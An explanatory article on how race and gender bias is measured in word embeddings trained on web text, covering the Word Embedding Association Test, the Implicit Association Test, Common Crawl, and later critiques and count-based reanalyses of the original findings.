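# Race and gender bias in word embeddings trained on web-scale text

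## Word vectors, web crawls and tests of human association

A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of numbers that represents a word. Software computes the numbers from the words that appear near it in a large body of text, so words used in similar ways get similar lists. Search engines, document classifiers and programs that score how positive or negative a product review is have relied on word vectors. Larger language models now do much of that work, but Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, still consider word vectors useful where computing power or training text is scarce, and where researchers want a model they can inspect.

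Since 2016 researchers have also used these vectors to study bias. In vectors built from large crawls of the web, White American first names are closer to pleasant words than Black American first names are, and women's names are closer to family words than men's names are. "Bias" here means a measured difference of this kind between two groups' words, whether or not it does harm. Many of the word lists in these experiments come from a psychological test of human reaction times, so understanding the results requires some knowledge of that test, as well as of the vectors and the web text behind them.

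### How a program learns a word vector

Word vectors build on the view, held by linguists in the 1950s, that the words around a word reveal its meaning. "Doctor" and "nurse" both appear near "hospital" and "patient", so a program that predicts the neighbours of either word does better if it treats the two similarly. The program starts by giving each word a vector, which is a list of random numbers, commonly 300 of them. It then gradually adjusts the numbers until they predict which words occur together, without being given any definitions. Through this process, the vectors also pick up whatever regularities the text contains about nurses, roses or people named Emily.

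Most of the vectors in this research come from three programs. The oldest is word2vec, which Google released in 2013. It has two versions, called skip-gram, which predicts a word's neighbours from the word, and continuous bag of words, which predicts the word from its neighbours. In a common form of the training, the program also draws a few random words as false neighbours for every true pair. It scores each pair by the dot product of the two vectors, which is found by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. The program converts a score of s into a probability of 1/(1 + e^−s) that the pair is genuine, and adjusts the vectors so that true pairs score higher and false ones lower.

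GloVe, which a Stanford group built in 2014, first counts how often each word occurs within a few words of every other word in the text, giving nearer neighbours more weight. It then fits the vectors so that the dot product of two words' vectors, plus a constant for each word, is close to the logarithm of their count. On this logarithmic scale, the step from 10 shared appearances to 100 is as large as the step from 100 to 1,000.

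Facebook's fastText uses the same guessing method as word2vec but can also use pieces of words. *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information* (Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues, 2016) introduced a version that cuts each word into overlapping strings of three to six characters, learns a vector for each string, and adds these vectors up. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the three-character pieces of "where" as <wh, whe, her, ere and re>, with angle brackets marking the start and end of the word. The program also includes the whole word, <where>. This helps with rare words, since an uncommon first name can take part of its vector from spellings it shares with more common words. The method also produces vectors for words that never occurred in the training text.

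All three programs produce static embeddings, which give each word a single vector regardless of the sentence it appears in. The name "Will" therefore shares its vector with the verb. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) ran into this problem in an experiment on first names and dropped the 20% of names whose vectors were least like those of other names.

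### Cosine similarity

To measure how closely two words are associated, researchers take the cosine of the angle between their vectors. For vectors a and b,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|),

where a · b is the dot product and |a| is the length of a, that is, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

Suppose that vectors had two numbers instead of 300, and that "rose" were (3, 4), "love" (4, 3) and "filth" (4, −3). Each has a length of 5. The dot product of "rose" and "love" is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, and dividing it by the product of their lengths, 25, gives a cosine of 0.96. For "rose" and "filth" the dot product is 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0, so the cosine is 0 and the two vectors are at right angles. The cosine ranges from −1, for vectors that point in opposite directions, to 1, for vectors that point in the same direction. Length doesn't affect it, so both results would be the same if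 "rose" were (6, 8).

In Google's demonstration, the nearest word to "france" is "spain", with a similarity of 0.68, followed by "belgium" at 0.67 and "netherlands" at 0.65. These figures have no natural unit, as Caliskan-Islam and colleagues concede, so nobody can interpret 0.68 by itself. Researchers therefore compare similarities, asking whether "rose" is nearer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones, and whether the gap is wider than it is for "wasp". They also average over lists of words, because any single word has unrelated meanings that would distort the result.

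### The training text

Most researchers download ready-made word vectors rather than train their own on web text, and the same few sets recur throughout the literature. Sizes are in tokens, which are roughly words.

| Vectors | Training text | Size | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec (2013) | Google News | about 100 billion words | 3 million words and phrases |
| GloVe (2014) | Common Crawl | 840 billion tokens | 2.2 million |
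| fastText (2017) | Common Crawl | 600 billion tokens | 2 million |
| GloVe (2024) | Web pages, Reddit and books | 220 billion tokens | 1.2 million |

The fastText figure comes from Facebook's download page, *English word vectors*, which lists one version with word pieces and one without. *Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations* (Mikolov, Grave and colleagues, 2017) gives 630 billion words for what appears to be the same text.

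Common Crawl, the source of the two largest sets, is a small California nonprofit that has kept a free archive of web pages since 2008. It now publishes about one crawl a month. The November 2026 crawl holds 2.2 billion pages, according to Common Crawl. The June crawl took a little over two weeks and reached 33.6 million registered domains. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) counts 479 million addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. The crawler saves the code and text of pages, seldom images or PDFs, and covers only some of each site's pages. For example, the archive includes some Wikipedia articles but never the whole encyclopedia.

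In *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, Baack (2024) used documents and interviews with the director and the main crawl engineer to reconstruct how the crawler chooses pages. For some years the organisation relied mostly on lists of addresses that other companies donated, and the search engine startup blekko was one of the biggest donors. Since 2017 it has ranked domains by harmonic centrality, a score that rises with the number of other domains that link to a site. A direct link counts in full, a link through one other domain counts half, and more distant links count less. The crawler is more likely to include domains with high scores, and it fetches more of their pages. About half the addresses in each monthly crawl have appeared before.

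The crawl leans heavily towards some parts of the web. Most of the text is English, partly because the crawler runs from the United States and multilingual sites tend to serve it their English version. Facebook and other large social media platforms block the crawler, as do a growing number of publishers, including the New York Times. Staff try to keep out spam but leave in hate speech because researchers may want to measure it. The engineer still considers the crawl "reasonably representative" but rejects the common idea that it contains the entire web. Baack is more critical, with good reason. Selection by links makes content from communities with little standing online less likely to be included, and nobody can say how much is missing because the size of the web is unknown.

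Even a complete copy of the web would not be a representative sample of people, because some people write thousands of pages and many write none. A crawl has no reliable record of each author's race, age or country, so researchers cannot reweight it as a pollster reweights a survey. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues call such text "not representative of any one population", though they suspect it leans American. The 2014 GloVe vectors, which bias researchers have tested most often, also predate the switch to link scores. Carlson and colleagues, one of whom helped to build the original vectors, acknowledge that the team never carefully documented which data it used or how it prepared them. The fastText vectors are better documented. Mikolov and colleagues took the May 2017 crawl, kept English documents, discarded low-quality ones and removed duplicate sentences.

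### The Implicit Association Test

The Implicit Association Test (IAT), which the psychologist Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998, infers a person's associations from speed. Words appear on a screen one at a time, and the participant sorts each as quickly as possible with a left or a right key. The version with flowers and insects goes like this:

1. The participant presses left for flowers (tulip, daisy) and right for insects (wasp, maggot).
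2. The participant presses left for pleasant words (peace, rainbow) and right for unpleasant ones (filth, poison).
3. The two tasks share the keys: left for a flower or a pleasant word, right for an insect or an unpleasant word.
4. Flowers and insects swap sides, and the participant practises the new arrangement.
5. The tasks share the keys again: left for an insect or a pleasant word, right for a flower or an unpleasant word.

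Most people sort faster in step 3 than in step 5. Psychologists interpret this gap as a sign that participants associate flowers with pleasantness, which makes it easier to use one key for both. Some participants do the two pairings in the opposite order to control for the effect of practice. Researchers can test racial associations with the same procedure by replacing flowers and insects with White and Black first names.

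Psychologists report the gap as an effect size, d. This is the difference between two means divided by a standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. If the means are 100 milliseconds apart and the standard deviation is 200 milliseconds, d is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For two groups with bell-shaped scores, a d of 0.8 means the average member of the higher group outscores about 79% of the lower group. The original experiment on flowers and insects, with 32 participants, gave a d of 1.35.

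Studies of word vectors use the symbol d for a different quantity than studies of people do. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), the counterpart of the IAT for vectors, replaces reaction time with cosine similarity, and its formula uses the spread among words instead of people. Its d cannot exceed 2. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, who devised the test, warn against comparing the two values directly, so a d of 1.4 from vectors does not show a stronger bias than a d of 1.2 from people. The values alone show little more than whether the two biases have the same direction.

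### What the IAT measures

Many psychologists first took an IAT score as a measure of an individual's attitude, one that the person may not admit to or know about. If so, people with high scores on the race version should treat Black and White people more differently than people with low scores do. In 2013, Frederick Oswald and colleagues tested this in a meta-analysis of studies that had measured both IAT scores and some form of discrimination. The average correlation was about 0.15, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This means that IAT scores account for about 2% of the variation in behaviour, and simple questionnaires predicted behaviour no worse than the IAT did.

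Greenwald, Mahzarin Banaji and Brian Nosek replied in 2015. An earlier meta-analysis by Greenwald and other colleagues had found a correlation of about 0.24 for racial IATs. The reply attributed most of the gap between that figure and the lower one from Oswald's group to the choice of studies, since Oswald's group had included many comparisons for which no theory predicted a link. Its main argument, which did not depend on the higher figure, was that a small effect can do great harm when it affects many people at once or the same person repeatedly. Oswald's group answered that nobody had shown that such accumulated harm follows from IAT scores. The two sides are closer on whether the test can predict what a particular person will do, because even a correlation of 0.24 accounts for less than 6% of the variation, which is too little for that purpose.

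The weak correlation is less of a problem under the "bias of crowds" view, which Keith Payne, Heidi Vuletich and Kristjen Lundberg proposed in 2017 and Payne and Jason Hannay developed into an account of systemic racism in 2021. On this view, the test mainly picks up associations that a person's surroundings keep bringing to mind. One person's score shifts a good deal between sittings, yet regional averages hold steady and correlate with regional differences in how groups fare. Payne and colleagues conclude that the average is informative about the place even though a single score reveals little about the person. Paul Connor and Ellen Evers objected in 2020 that any noisy measure of individuals would behave this way, because errors cancel out in an average, so steady regional averages can't show which explanation is right.

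Word vectors bear on this dispute because a program with no attitudes can learn associations from text alone. In 2025 Apsel and Jones, in *Decomposing Implicit Bias in Distributional Semantic Models*, found that simple counts of which words occur together in web text were enough to reproduce the IAT's associations, and took this as support for the view that implicit bias reflects regularities of the environment. The support is limited, because the counts show that the regularities are there to learn but not whether people learn them from text, from daily life or from one another. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had put the point more cautiously, as a null hypothesis. They argued that anyone offering a more elaborate explanation of how prejudice passes between people should first check how much language learning alone would account for.

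### Four human yardsticks

Reaction times were the first standard against which researchers compared word vectors, and they remain the most common, though not the only one. The samples range from a few dozen people in a laboratory to tens of thousands online. The dispute over the IAT also applies to these comparisons.

In surveys, people state directly what they believe about a group, or what they think others believe. These responses are easier to interpret, but people can adjust their answers to look better.

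Field experiments record what people do when they don't know they are in a study. In the best-known one, from 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan put White-sounding or Black-sounding names on nearly 5,000 résumés and sent them in response to 1,300 job advertisements. Résumés with White-sounding names were 50% more likely to lead to an interview invitation. This is direct evidence of discrimination, but only by the employers who placed those advertisements and only at the first stage of hiring.

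Official statistics describe actual conditions rather than people's beliefs about them. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the percentage of women in each occupation, and the census gives the share of women among people with a given first name. Unlike agreement with the other yardsticks, agreement with these figures shows that the vectors carry accurate information. If the closeness of "nurse" to "she" matches the share of women in nursing, the vector accurately reflects the labour market, but a program that used it to rank applicants for nursing jobs could still put men at a disadvantage.

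## The first race and gender tests on a web crawl

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published the best-known application of the IAT's word lists to web text, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, in *Science* in April 2017. They tested the 2014 GloVe vectors from Common Crawl. They chose IATs that dealt with widespread attitudes and used words instead of pictures, then applied their own formula to the same words. Every association they tested had the same direction in the vectors as in people.

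The article is the final version of the 2016 preprint by Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, whose first author now publishes as Caliskan. Its title omits the preprint's "necessarily" and changes "human biases" to "human-like biases". In an April 2017 addition to a blog post, Bryson (2016) called the article "way better and more accurate" than the preprint, which is a good reason to prefer the article's figures where the two differ.

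### From cosines to an effect size

A WEAT needs four lists of words. Two lists, X and Y, hold the target words, such as White and Black first names. The other two, A and B, hold the attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. The calculation starts with one target word, w. Its association score is its average cosine similarity to the A words minus its average similarity to the B words:

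s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B.

A name with a positive score is closer, on average, to the pleasant words. The test statistic adds up the scores in each group of names and takes the difference between the totals:

S(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s(x, A, B) over all x in X − sum of s(y, A, B) over all y in Y.

In an invented example, two White names score 0.10 and 0.06, and two Black names score −0.04 and −0.02. The totals are 0.16 and −0.06, so the statistic is 0.22.

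A gap of that size could be a coincidence. To find out how likely that is, the researcher runs a permutation test, which pools all the names, divides them into two equal groups in every possible way, and calculates S for each division. The p-value is the share of divisions with a larger S than the real one. (The article's prose describes shuffling the attribute words, but its formula shuffles the target words.)

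Four names allow only six divisions, and S comes to 0.22, 0.06, 0.02, −0.02, −0.06 and −0.22. None of these exceeds 0.22, so the formula as printed gives a p-value of 0. That is misleading because the real division is one of the six, and statisticians usually count it. Counting it makes the p-value 1/6, or about 0.17, which is the lowest four names can give. Researchers normally call a result significant only when p is below 0.05. Longer lists remove this problem because they allow more divisions. Two groups of eight names allow 12,870, and two groups of 32 allow nearly two billion billion, so a program has to draw a random sample of them.

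The effect size divides the gap between the two group averages by the standard deviation of all the scores:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together.

In the example, the averages are 0.08 and −0.03, the gap is 0.11 and the standard deviation is 0.057, so d is about 1.92. This standard deviation is the population version, which divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of words. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) uses the sample version, which divides by one less. That would lower d to 1.66 here, but with 64 names the two versions give nearly the same d.

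Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) proved in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* that, with the population version, d always lies between −2 and 2. The standard deviation covers both groups, so moving them further apart increases both the gap and the spread by which the formula divides it. d reaches 2 only when all the names within each group have identical scores.

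### The ten tests

Caliskan and colleagues reported ten tests, eight of which correspond to tests given to people. The first two, on flowers and musical instruments, checked whether the method could recover associations nobody disputes.

| Target words | Attribute words | People tested | d, people | Words per target group | d, vectors | p, vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 32 | 1.35 | 25 | 1.50 | 10⁻⁷ |
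| Instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 32 | 1.66 | 25 | 1.53 | 10⁻⁷ |
| White, Black names from the IAT | Pleasant, unpleasant | 26 | 1.17 | 32 | 1.41 | 10⁻⁸ |
| White, Black names from résumés | Pleasant, unpleasant (25 each) | none | none | 16 | 1.50 | 10⁻⁴ |
| White, Black names from résumés | Pleasant, unpleasant (8 each) | none | none | 16 | 1.28 | 10⁻³ |
| Men's, women's names | Career, family | 38,797 | 0.72 | 8 | 1.81 | 10⁻³ |
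| Mathematics, arts | Male, female terms | 28,108 | 0.82 | 8 | 1.06 | 0.018 |
| Science, arts | Male, female terms | 91 | 1.47 | 8 | 1.24 | 10⁻² |
| Mental, physical disease | Temporary, permanent | 135 | 1.01 | 6 | 1.38 | 10⁻² |
| Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | about 43,000 | 1.42 | 8 | 1.21 | 10⁻² |

A positive d means that the first target group is closer than the second to the first attribute group. So White names are closer to pleasant words than Black names are, men's names are closer to career words than women's names are, and mathematics is closer to male terms than the arts are.

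The effect sizes for race and gender are the same in the preprint and the article, but some details changed. The preprint by Caliskan and colleagues listed 83 participants for the IAT on science and arts, and the article lists 91. The exact numbers of participants for the two large online IATs come from the preprint, since the article rounds them to 39,000 and 28,000. The preprint also stated that all the tests remained significant with word2vec vectors trained on Google News, but according to the article's supplement, the test on young and old people's names failed with those vectors.

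The directions match in all eight comparisons, which is strong evidence that the vectors and the IAT pick up related associations. If each direction were a coin toss, all eight would match about once in 256 tries. But the correlation between the human and vector effect sizes is about −0.14, so a strong association in people does not predict a strong one in the vectors. For example, the career and family test has the smallest effect in people and the largest in the vectors.

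The race IAT had 50 names per group, but Caliskan and colleagues removed 18 Black names that were too rare in the crawl to have usable vectors. They also removed 18 White names at random to keep the groups equal. This left the more common Black names and an arbitrary selection of White names. Some of the remaining Black names are still much rarer than names like Emily, and *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (2022) argues that a low score may partly reflect that rarity.

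Researchers still use the ten lists. Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, applied them to three generative language models, which write text by predicting the next word: OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 and two versions of Mistral-7B from 2023. They gave each model a short prompt stating that certain words are associated, followed by a target word and "and". They then recorded the probability the model assigned to each attribute word as the continuation, scaled these probabilities to add up to 1, and used them in place of cosines in the effect-size formula. All ten associations had the same direction as in humans in all three models. The GPT-2 result is the least independent, because the team chose the prompt's wording partly by how well GPT-2's output matched human associations.

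### The names from the résumé experiment

Two of the race tests use names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, such as Emily and Greg or Lakisha and Jamal, and do not correspond to any IAT. In 2005, the two economists and Dolly Chugh argued that implicit bias helps explain why résumés with White-sounding names received more interview invitations.

If so, the names should carry different associations. Caliskan and colleagues took the experiment's 18 names per group, dropped two from each group because they were rare, and ran the test with two sets of attribute words. The 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words from the original IAT gave an effect size (d) of 1.50, and a shorter list of eight and eight from a later study gave 1.28.

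The lower figure is more informative. The long list of unpleasant words includes "jail", "poverty" and "murder", which might appear near Black names in web pages about prisons or poor neighbourhoods even if the writer feels no dislike. The short list has more general words, such as "agony", "nasty" and "awful", and the gap remains.

It is less clear how much this explains about hiring. In the preprint's discussion, the researchers wrote that biases in language can replicate a known case of prejudiced decision-making. In the article, they presented the result only as additional evidence that implicit bias contributes to the hiring gap. The second claim is easier to defend because they did not simulate any hiring decisions, and a WEAT compares only the averages of two groups. The case would be stronger if the individual names with the lowest scores had also received the fewest invitations,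 but a WEAT does not measure that.

### Women's share of occupations and first names

Some associations in the vectors match facts about the population. To measure this, Caliskan and colleagues devised a second test, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test, which gives each word its own score:

s(w, A, B) = (mean of cos(w, a) − mean of cos(w, b)) / standard deviation of cos(w, x) over all x in A and B.

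Here A contains eight female terms, such as "she" and "sister", and B contains eight male terms, such as "he" and "brother". The division adjusts for differences in how widely each word's similarities are scattered. The researchers then checked whether each word's score predicts a real percentage.

The percentages of women in each occupation came from 2015 US Bureau of Labor Statistics data. Many official job titles have several words, but the GloVe vectors cover only single words, so the researchers shortened titles where they could, turning "chemical engineer" into "engineer", and left out those they couldn't shorten. For the remaining 50 occupations, the correlation between the score and the percentage of women was 0.90, so a straight line through the scores would account for 81% of the variation in women's share.

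The second comparison used 50 first names that both women and men have, such as Kelly, Jesse and Taylor. Caliskan and colleagues divided the range from 0% to 100% women into ten bands and took the most popular names in each, according to the 1990 census. Most first names belong almost entirely to one sex, so these names were a harder test than a random sample would have been. The correlation was 0.84. They suggest that it was lower than for occupations because the census data were 25 years old.

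These correlations show that the vectors put occupations and names in roughly the right order, but not that the differences are the right size. Doubling every score would leave the correlation unchanged, so vectors could exaggerate the difference between nurses and engineers and still reach 0.90.

Even accurate averages can produce errors about individuals. The article's supplement gives an example from Google Translate as it worked at the time. Turkish has one pronoun, "o", for both "he" and "she", so the program used the more common gender for each job. It translated "O bir doktor" as "He is a doctor" and "O bir hemşire" as "She is a nurse".

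### Why the race and gender scores cannot be ranked

The figures in the table can't be used to rank gender bias against racial bias, either in the vectors or in people. The vectors have a higher figure for gender (1.81) than for race (1.41), but the human figure is higher for race (1.17) than for career and family (0.72).

The race and gender tests measure different things. The race tests use pleasant and unpleasant words, so they measure whether a group has positive or negative associations. The gender tests use social roles and fields of study. A woman's name can be close to "wedding" and "children" without being close to anything unpleasant. "Family" is even one of the 25 pleasant words in the race test, so closeness to it counts in a group's favour there but as a stereotype in the gender test. To compare racial and gender bias, a researcher would at least have to test men's and women's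 names on the same pleasant and unpleasant words.

The standard deviation is also a problem. The "subjects" of a WEAT are words, so the standard deviation measures how much the names on the list differ from one another. The invented names from earlier show how this affects d. In each row below, the White names average 0.08 and the Black names average −0.03.

| White names | Black names | Gap between averages | d |
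|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08, 0.08 | −0.03, −0.03 | 0.11 | 2.00 |
| 0.10, 0.06 | −0.04, −0.02 | 0.11 | 1.92 |
| 0.16, 0.00 | −0.10, 0.04 | 0.11 | 1.18 |

The gap is the same throughout, but d falls as the names within each group become more varied. Schröder and colleagues make the general point that a change in spread can alter the effect size without changing whether the two groups are separable. The career and family test has eight names per group, nearly all common, such as John, Paul, Amy and Lisa, while the race test has 32 per group, including unusual ones. A more uniform list would tend to produce a higher d even if the underlying gap were no larger.

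A more useful way to interpret d is to convert it to d² / 4, which, when d is calculated with the population standard deviation, is the share of the variation in scores that lies between the two groups. That share is about 50% for the race test (d = 1.41) and 82% for the gender test (d = 1.81). Career and family words therefore separate the chosen men's and women's names more cleanly than pleasant and unpleasant words separate the chosen White and Black names. This result describes those lists and does not show which bias is larger or more harmful.

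The undivided scores aren't comparable across tests either. Schröder and colleagues showed that the highest possible association score for a word depends on the attribute lists. If all the attribute vectors have length 1, the limit is the distance between the average A vector and the average B vector. This distance is different for pleasant and unpleasant words than for career and family words, so a gap of 0.05 in one test is not equivalent to a gap of 0.05 in the other.

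The shape of the vector space is another reason for caution. Cosine similarity works best when vectors point evenly in all directions, but in practice they tend to bunch together. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, examined a smaller GloVe model, trained on 6 billion tokens of Wikipedia and news, in which two random words have an average cosine of 0.19 instead of roughly 0. They subtracted the average vector from every word's vector, then rescaled the space so that the vectors varied equally in every direction, a procedure known as whitening.

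After the correction, the d for the IAT's racial names fell from 0.95 to 0.24 and was no longer significant. The d for the names from the résumé experiment fell from 1.32 to 0.81 but remained significant, while the d for career and family barely changed, from 1.72 to 1.63. Ono and colleagues could not establish why race scores drop more than others.

The corrected figures are probably better for this model, because whitening brought its cosines closer to people's ratings of how related two words are. On one standard set of word pairs, the correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.59, though whitening made word2vec slightly worse on the same set. The result doesn't necessarily apply to the Common Crawl vectors, which have 300 numbers per word instead of 100 and come from far more text. But it shows that the gap between a race score and a gender score can depend heavily on a technical choice unrelated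 to race or gender.

### Whether the choice of words produces the result

In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) made the more basic objection that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, and that a researcher can make almost any word look male or female by choosing suitable attribute words. Their main example compares "door" with "curtain", two words that should have no gender.

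| Attribute words | Test statistic | d | p | Conclusion from the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "masculine", "feminine" | 0.021 | 2 | 0 | "door" is more male than "curtain" |
| "girlish", "boyish" | −0.042 | −2 | 0.5 | inconclusive |
| "woman", "man" | 0.071 | 2 | 0 | "door" is more female than "curtain" |

The first and last rows contradict each other, yet both have the largest possible effect size and an apparently perfect p-value. The effect size is so large because each target group has only one word. That leaves two scores, whose standard deviation is always half the distance between them. The effect size is the distance divided by this standard deviation, so it is always 2 or −2, however small the distance is. In another of their examples, a test statistic of 0.001 for "dog" and "cat" also gives a d of 2.

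This is a valid warning about very short lists, but it applies much less to the tests on names. The extreme effect sizes come from using single words and would appear with any pair of vectors, including random ones. The p-values also come from using single words. Two words can be divided in only two ways, so the printed formula can only return 0 or 0.5, and a researcher who counts the real division can never get below 0.5. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe the results for "door" as highly significant, but they aren't significant if the real division is counted.

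Caliskan and colleagues used between six and 32 words per target group rather than single words. Psychologists had published the word lists years earlier for experiments on people, and the vectors were ready-made too. This leaves little room for the deliberate selection that the "door" example illustrates. The race result also held with different names and with different pleasant and unpleasant words.

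A word list taken from an earlier study can still represent its subject poorly. The career words in the gender test include "executive", "corporation" and "salary", which suggest office work and management more than work in general. A list with "classroom", "clinic" and "shift" might give a smaller gap. Two reasonable terms for the same concept can also give opposite results, as "masculine" and "man" did.

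Ethayarajh and colleagues also objected to cosine similarity. In the embeddings they studied, common words tend to have longer vectors than rare ones. Suppose a word w, with a vector of length 1, is equally associated with two attribute words, so that its dot product with each is 2. If the more common attribute word has a vector of length 5 and the rarer one a vector of length 4, the cosines are 0.4 and 0.5. The word w then appears more strongly associated with the rarer attribute word, although nothing in the text supports this.

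They accept that this rarely matters for gender, because words like "man" and "woman" are about equally common. Pleasant and unpleasant words don't come in such pairs, so the objection applies mainly to race. Part of the distortion should cancel out in the race test, since it affects White and Black names alike and the test subtracts one group's average from the other's. How much remains depends on which words the test uses.

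Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed a replacement measure based on a group axis, a direction that runs from words for one group to words for another. They take the vector differences between pairs such as "man" and "woman", find the main direction the differences share, and scale it to length 1. A word's association is the dot product of its vector with this axis. Because the measure doesn't divide by the length of the word's vector, researchers can calculate a counterpart from word counts in the training text, which lets them separate the bias in the text from whatever the training program adds.

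For skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia, the average gender association of 68 stereotyped words, ignoring direction, was 0.25 in the text and 0.45 in the vectors. The association of "nurse" with women rose from 0.19 to 1.05. The average for 200 neutral words hardly changed, from 0.125 to 0.119. The calculation relies on assumed values for two constants, so the exact amount of amplification is uncertain. Still, critics of WEAT found gender stereotypes in word vectors using their own measure, so the original gender results are unlikely to be a product of the WEAT formula alone. Race has no equally good check, because White and Black first names don't form pairs as "king" and "queen" do.

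In *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023) examined the problem of short lists by simulating tests with eight words in each list and no real bias. They drew every similarity at random from the same distribution. They reported that about 38% of these tests gave an effect size at least as extreme as 1.27, which would make many published results look unremarkable. That percentage cannot be right for the simulation they describe, because 16 independent scores from a single bell-shaped distribution should give an effect size that extreme, in either direction, less than 1% of the time.

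Their argument about averaging does not depend on that percentage. A WEAT reduces each name to one score before testing, which discards the variation among the attribute words. Amy's score might come from being similarly close to all eight family words or from a very strong link to "wedding" alone. The permutation test shuffles only the names, so a low p-value means that a random division of these names would seldom produce such a large gap. It does not show that eight other family words would produce the gap too.

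Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak reanalysed gender, race and religion word lists from a 2019 study with a statistical model that keeps every pair of words separate. The uncertainty ranges were wide, and stereotyped words were usually only a little closer than neutral words to the group in question. Results also varied widely between group words. "Muslim" was closest to the attributes listed as stereotypes of Muslims, whereas "priest" was closest to ordinary human attributes and showed no clear pattern among the stereotypes. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak recommend using longer lists, adding a control group of neutral words, and examining the individual pairs behind each average.

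## Which word pairings in web text carry each association

A WEAT can detect an association in word vectors, but it can't show which pairings in the text produced it, because training has compressed them into 300 numbers per word. Apsel and Jones therefore reran the ten tests of Caliskan and colleagues using direct word counts from web text instead of vectors, then broke each score into its parts.

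### Neighbours and shared neighbours

"Boat" and "dock" often appear close together, which is called first-order co-occurrence. "Boat" and "ship" may seldom appear together, since a writer usually picks one or the other, but both appear near words like "captain" and "harbour". This is second-order co-occurrence. Cosine similarity mixes the two, and according to *Measuring Societal Biases from Text Corpora with Smoothed First-Order Co-occurrence* (2018), it also reflects longer chains, in which two words share only neighbours of neighbours. A high cosine similarity between "Emily" and "love" therefore doesn't show that anyone wrote the two words in the same sentence.

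For first-order co-occurrence, Apsel and Jones used positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI), which compares how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

PPMI(w₁, w₂) = max( log₂ [ P(w₁, w₂) / (P(w₁) × P(w₂)) ], 0 )

P(w₁, w₂) is the probability that the words occur within five words of each other, and P(w₁) and P(w₂) are the probabilities of each word separately. Suppose "boat" and "dock" would appear together by chance twice in a million stretches of text, but they actually appear together 32 times. The ratio is 16, so the PPMI is 4, because 2⁴ = 16. The formula replaces negative values with 0, on the grounds that they are often noise, so a pair that never appears together gets the same score as a pair that appears together exactly as often as expected by chance.

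For second-order co-occurrence, the program lists each word's strongest neighbours, meaning those with the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI, the same quantity without the cut-off at 0). It then scores the overlap between the two lists:

SOC-PMI(w₁, w₂) = f(w₁, w₂) / β₁ + f(w₂, w₁) / β₂

f(w₁, w₂) takes the neighbours of w₁ that are also on the list for w₂, raises each one's PMI with w₂ to the power γ, and adds up the results. β₁ and β₂ are the lengths of the two lists. Apsel and Jones tuned γ and the list lengths by hand, using published ratings of which words are similar and which are merely related, so the second-order results depend partly on their choices.

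### The ten tests on raw counts

Apsel and Jones used the validation portion of C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl. After they reduced words to their dictionary forms and removed function words such as "the", about 67.2 million tokens remained. The GloVe vectors that Caliskan and colleagues tested were trained on 840 billion tokens, including function words. Apsel and Jones then replaced the cosines in the WEAT formula with the two count-based scores.

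| Association tested | First-order d | p | Second-order d | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects: pleasantness | 1.02 | < 0.001 | 1.39 | < 0.001 |
| Instruments, weapons: pleasantness | 1.37 | < 0.001 | 1.31 | < 0.001 |
| White, Black names from the IAT: pleasantness | 0.92 | < 0.001 | 0.91 | < 0.001 |
| White, Black names from résumés: pleasantness, 25 words each | 0.82 | 0.003 | 0.54 | 0.059 |
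| White, Black names from résumés: pleasantness, 8 words each | 0.63 | 0.024 | −0.18 | 0.705 |
| Men's, women's names: career and family | 1.67 | < 0.001 | 1.40 | 0.002 |
| Mathematics, arts: male and female terms | 1.20 | 0.008 | 0.45 | 0.191 |
| Science, arts: male and female terms | 1.33 | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.306 |
| Mental, physical disease: temporary and permanent | 0.34 | 0.268 | 1.71 | < 0.001 |
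| Young, old people's names: pleasantness | 0.88 | 0.047 | 0.56 | 0.146 |

Nine of the ten associations are significant in first-order counts and five in second-order counts. The disease association is the only one that is not significant in first-order counts, but it has the largest second-order effect, so every association appears in at least one kind of count.

Two borderline results weaken the contrast between nine and five significant tests. The first test with résumé names narrowly misses significance in second-order counts, and the age test narrowly reaches it in first-order counts. With 20 tests and a threshold of 0.05, one false positive would not be surprising. The career and family result is much firmer, with large effects in both kinds of count.

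The two tests with résumé names use the same names, so the attribute words must explain why the second-order effect falls from 0.54 to −0.18. Apsel and Jones suggest that either the length of the lists or the particular words could be responsible. News about crime or poor areas may give Black names some of the same neighbours as words on the longer list, such as "jail". *Measuring Societal Biases from Text Corpora with Smoothed First-Order Co-occurrence* warns more generally that shared neighbours can bring in concepts that have little or nothing to do with the group.

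A program can find nearly all the associations from first-order counts alone, but GloVe may have learned them from other patterns. To find out, a researcher would have to remove the relevant pairings from the text and retrain the vectors.

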